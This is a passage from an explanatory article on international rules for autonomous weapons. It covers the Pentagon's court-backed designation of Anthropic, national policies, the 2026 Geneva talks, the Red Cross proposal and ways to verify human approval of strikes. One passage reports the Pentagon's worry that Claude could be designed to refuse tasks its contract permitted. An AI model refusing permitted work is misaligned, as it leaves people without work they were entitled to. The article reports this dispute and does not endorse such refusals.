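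Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon believed the contract permitted. The judges held that the designation depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and didn't question the company's motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for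 the department. Other federal agencies may still use Claude under this ruling. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The appeals court ruled on what the Pentagon may do about a supplier, but did not decide whether autonomous weapons are lawful or safe. "All lawful purposes" could include a drone that operates without a communications link, since neither the law of war nor the directive bans such drones outright. A supplier's refusal also has limited effect. Russia's V2U drone reportedly runs an object detector that anyone can download for free, so no company could have stopped Russia by withholding it.

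### Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine

Britain's policy comes closest to answering whether people must supervise an autonomous weapon while it operates. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which its defence ministry published in 2022, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or setting the weapon's operating limits beforehand. A drone without a communication link could therefore comply if people chose its area, duration and targets carefully enough.

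China's declared position covers very few weapons. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon: it must be lethal, act without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, have indiscriminate effects, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. A V2U without a modem is lethal and impossible to stop, but it probably doesn't learn in flight, so China could support a ban on weapons with all five characteristics and still build drones like the V2U.

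In Geneva, Russia has used a definition of autonomous weapons that excludes ordnance. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition might not cover the Molniya and the V2U. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, a Russian delegate said human control was important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to decide what form it takes, according to the transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Under that approach, a state could say that planning a drone's route is enough control.

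Ukraine's clearest public rule, as Ukrainian media have reported it, requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming each target. Using a drone that searches an area alone would break this rule. LB.ua also lists Ukraine among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol on these weapons.

### What the Geneva experts agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 states parties. Each of its protocols covers a kind of weapon, such as mines, incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

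On 4 September 2026 the CCW's group of government experts adopted a set of non-binding elements for a possible "instrument", which may or may not be a treaty. The elements include a description of the weapons concerned, restrictions drawn from existing law, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. According to the chairman's summary, the risk measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its expected effects in different circumstances. A government that followed this requirement could not send a drone into a town if it knew only how the drone had performed on a test range.

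The chairman also put on record how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. A weapon counts if it *is capable of* selecting and attacking targets alone, whatever its designers intended. A formation that planners have picked out is a "specific group of targets" chosen by people. If planners choose only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the system is autonomous, according to a UN transcript of the session. A drone sent to attack any truck in a valley would therefore count, even if it had a working communications link.

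Late changes weakened the elements. An Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states responsible. The wording on the human role also changed. The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but by September delegates were referring to "control and human judgement". A government could read the later phrase to mean that only the judgement has to be human and that software may exercise the control.

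Shortly before the group adopted the report by consensus, Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 comes from, said it does not interpret the elements as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, they also allow autonomous functions within mission limits that a person authorised beforehand. The chairman agreed to put this interpretation on record, though other states do not necessarily share it. But nothing in his own summary clearly contradicts it, so governments could accept the elements and still use drones without a communications link.

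### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, made the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. By September, 70 of the convention's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate, but decisions required consensus, not a majority. After talks that ran through the night to 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

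The experts will spend two years developing the instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible, Anews reports. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Governments now have a deadline for a text but have not committed to obeying it. Until then, the conference's decision gives armies no new reason to keep or restore an operator link.

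Support was much broader at the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In October, 163 states in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a text calling for negotiations on an instrument. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and neither vote creates binding rules. The result shows that most governments want to negotiate, but a few militarily powerful ones do not. In 2025, 167 states in the Assembly voted for a broader resolution on military AI and five voted against it, including Russia and the United States, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

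### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty with two bans. The first would cover unpredictable autonomous weapons, which it has defined since 2021 as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This ban would make answering the second question a condition of use. People could argue about what counts as sufficient, but an army that had only a clean record from a test range would struggle to show that its weapon fell outside the ban.

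The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) also proposes limiting the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The law currently allows attacks on civilian objects that have become military objectives through their use, such as a lorry carrying shells. Under the proposal, an army could still attack that lorry, but only with a weapon whose target a person had chosen. This would remove the hardest classification problem, because a program would no longer have to determine what a civilian object was being used for. Autonomous weapons also could not target a petrol station's propane tanks, regardless of how the fuel was used.

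In its 2021 position, the organisation also calls for effective human supervision and for people to be able to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. A weapon without any communication link could not meet that requirement.

| Rule or proposal | Status | May nobody supervise the weapon after launch? | Must people understand its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding | Yes, if they can limit its effects beforehand | Enough to limit its effects |
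| 1907 treaty on naval mines | Binding on its parties | For drifting contact mines, an hour at most | No explicit rule |
| US Directive 3000.09 | American policy | Yes, normally after senior review | Operators must know its capabilities and limits |
| British policy of 2022 | British policy | Yes, if the preset limits suit the situation | Enough to set suitable limits |
| Geneva elements of September 2026 | Not binding | Probably, on Türkiye's reading | Its use and expected effects |
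| Red Cross proposal | Proposal | No | Enough to predict and explain its effects |

### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argue that general duties leave too much open to interpretation. The Austrian delegate warned in September that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. The British, Chinese and Russian positions already differ widely, so three armies could use the same drone and each claim to follow its own policy. Supporters also think time is short. The UN human rights office has warned that weapons that target people could increasingly reach armed groups and criminals unless states ban them.

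Russia says existing law already covers these weapons fully. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States made a similar case in a 2018 paper for the talks, arguing that automated identification and tracking can help weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less risk to civilians.

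The claim about accuracy is plausible for some weapons, such as a system that shoots down missiles over a ship. It is much weaker for a one-way drone that sends nothing back, because its users don't collect evidence of whether it spares civilians. The Russian version of the claim is also hard to reconcile with the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, if the Ukrainian account of that attack is right.

A stronger reply is that existing law is enough. Deliberately attacking a market is already a crime, and a second prohibition would not deter a government that ignores the first. But a specific rule can settle questions that a general duty leaves open to interpretation, such as whether a commander may send a drone without a communications link into a town. In 1995, for example, states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness rather than wait for courts to decide whether older rules already covered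 them.

American officials have also said that the United States may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Every military power can reason this way, and a treaty could help all of them if each trusted the others to comply. Governments could write one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997, but neither Russia nor the United States joined that ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since withdrawn from it because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if the countries that build most of them did not join.

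### Could anyone verify a rule?

Suppose a treaty requires a person to approve every target. A drone might be programmed to attack only when an object scores above 0.99 and the operator has pressed a button. A programmer can delete the second condition in a minute. The camera, computer and antenna stay the same, so an inspector who looked only at the hardware would miss the change. Counting weapons, which works for missile silos, therefore doesn't help much in checking compliance with such a treaty.

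The experts' emphasis on capability makes the problem harder, because a drone that can attack alone counts as autonomous even when a person supervises it, and a government could remove that ability before an inspection and restore it afterwards. The obvious check is to read the software, but governments will resist this. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the elements requires states to share source code or training data.

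A government could instead deposit a digital fingerprint of each approved version of the software with a neutral body. Investigators who recovered a drone could calculate its software's fingerprint and compare it with those on deposit. A match would show that the drone carried an approved version, without revealing how the software works, while a mismatch would be evidence that somebody had changed it. This only works if investigators can read the drone's memory, and a match wouldn't show that the approved version performed well. A government could also deposit fingerprints for hundreds of versions, including some that need no operator.

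A stronger safeguard would put the approval into the hardware. A separate chip could control the fuse and arm the warhead only after receiving a valid message from the operator:

1. After launch, the chip generates a random number and the drone transmits it.
2. The operator looks at the target and approves the attack.
3. The ground station signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the ground.
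4. The chip checks the signature and arms the warhead.

Nobody could prepare the approval before launch, because the number wouldn't exist yet, and a new target-selection program couldn't forge the signature. Inspectors could check randomly chosen drones to see whether anyone had bypassed the chip. But the drone would have to transmit, which armies avoid by removing the antenna, and jamming would make it harmless. The army could also program the ground station to sign every request automatically, in which case the chip would prove that the link had worked but not that a person had looked at anything.

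Many rules of war, including the ban on blinding lasers, have no inspectors. Governments usually learn of violations from victims, witnesses and captured weapons. With this kind of evidence, it would be easier to check a treaty that required every armed drone to carry a working receiver, through which an operator could stop it, than one about human judgement. Ukraine did not need access to Russian factories to find that the V2U drones it intercepted in autumn 2025 no longer had modems. If the modems had still been there, investigators would have needed other evidence to find out whether anyone was using them to communicate with the drones.
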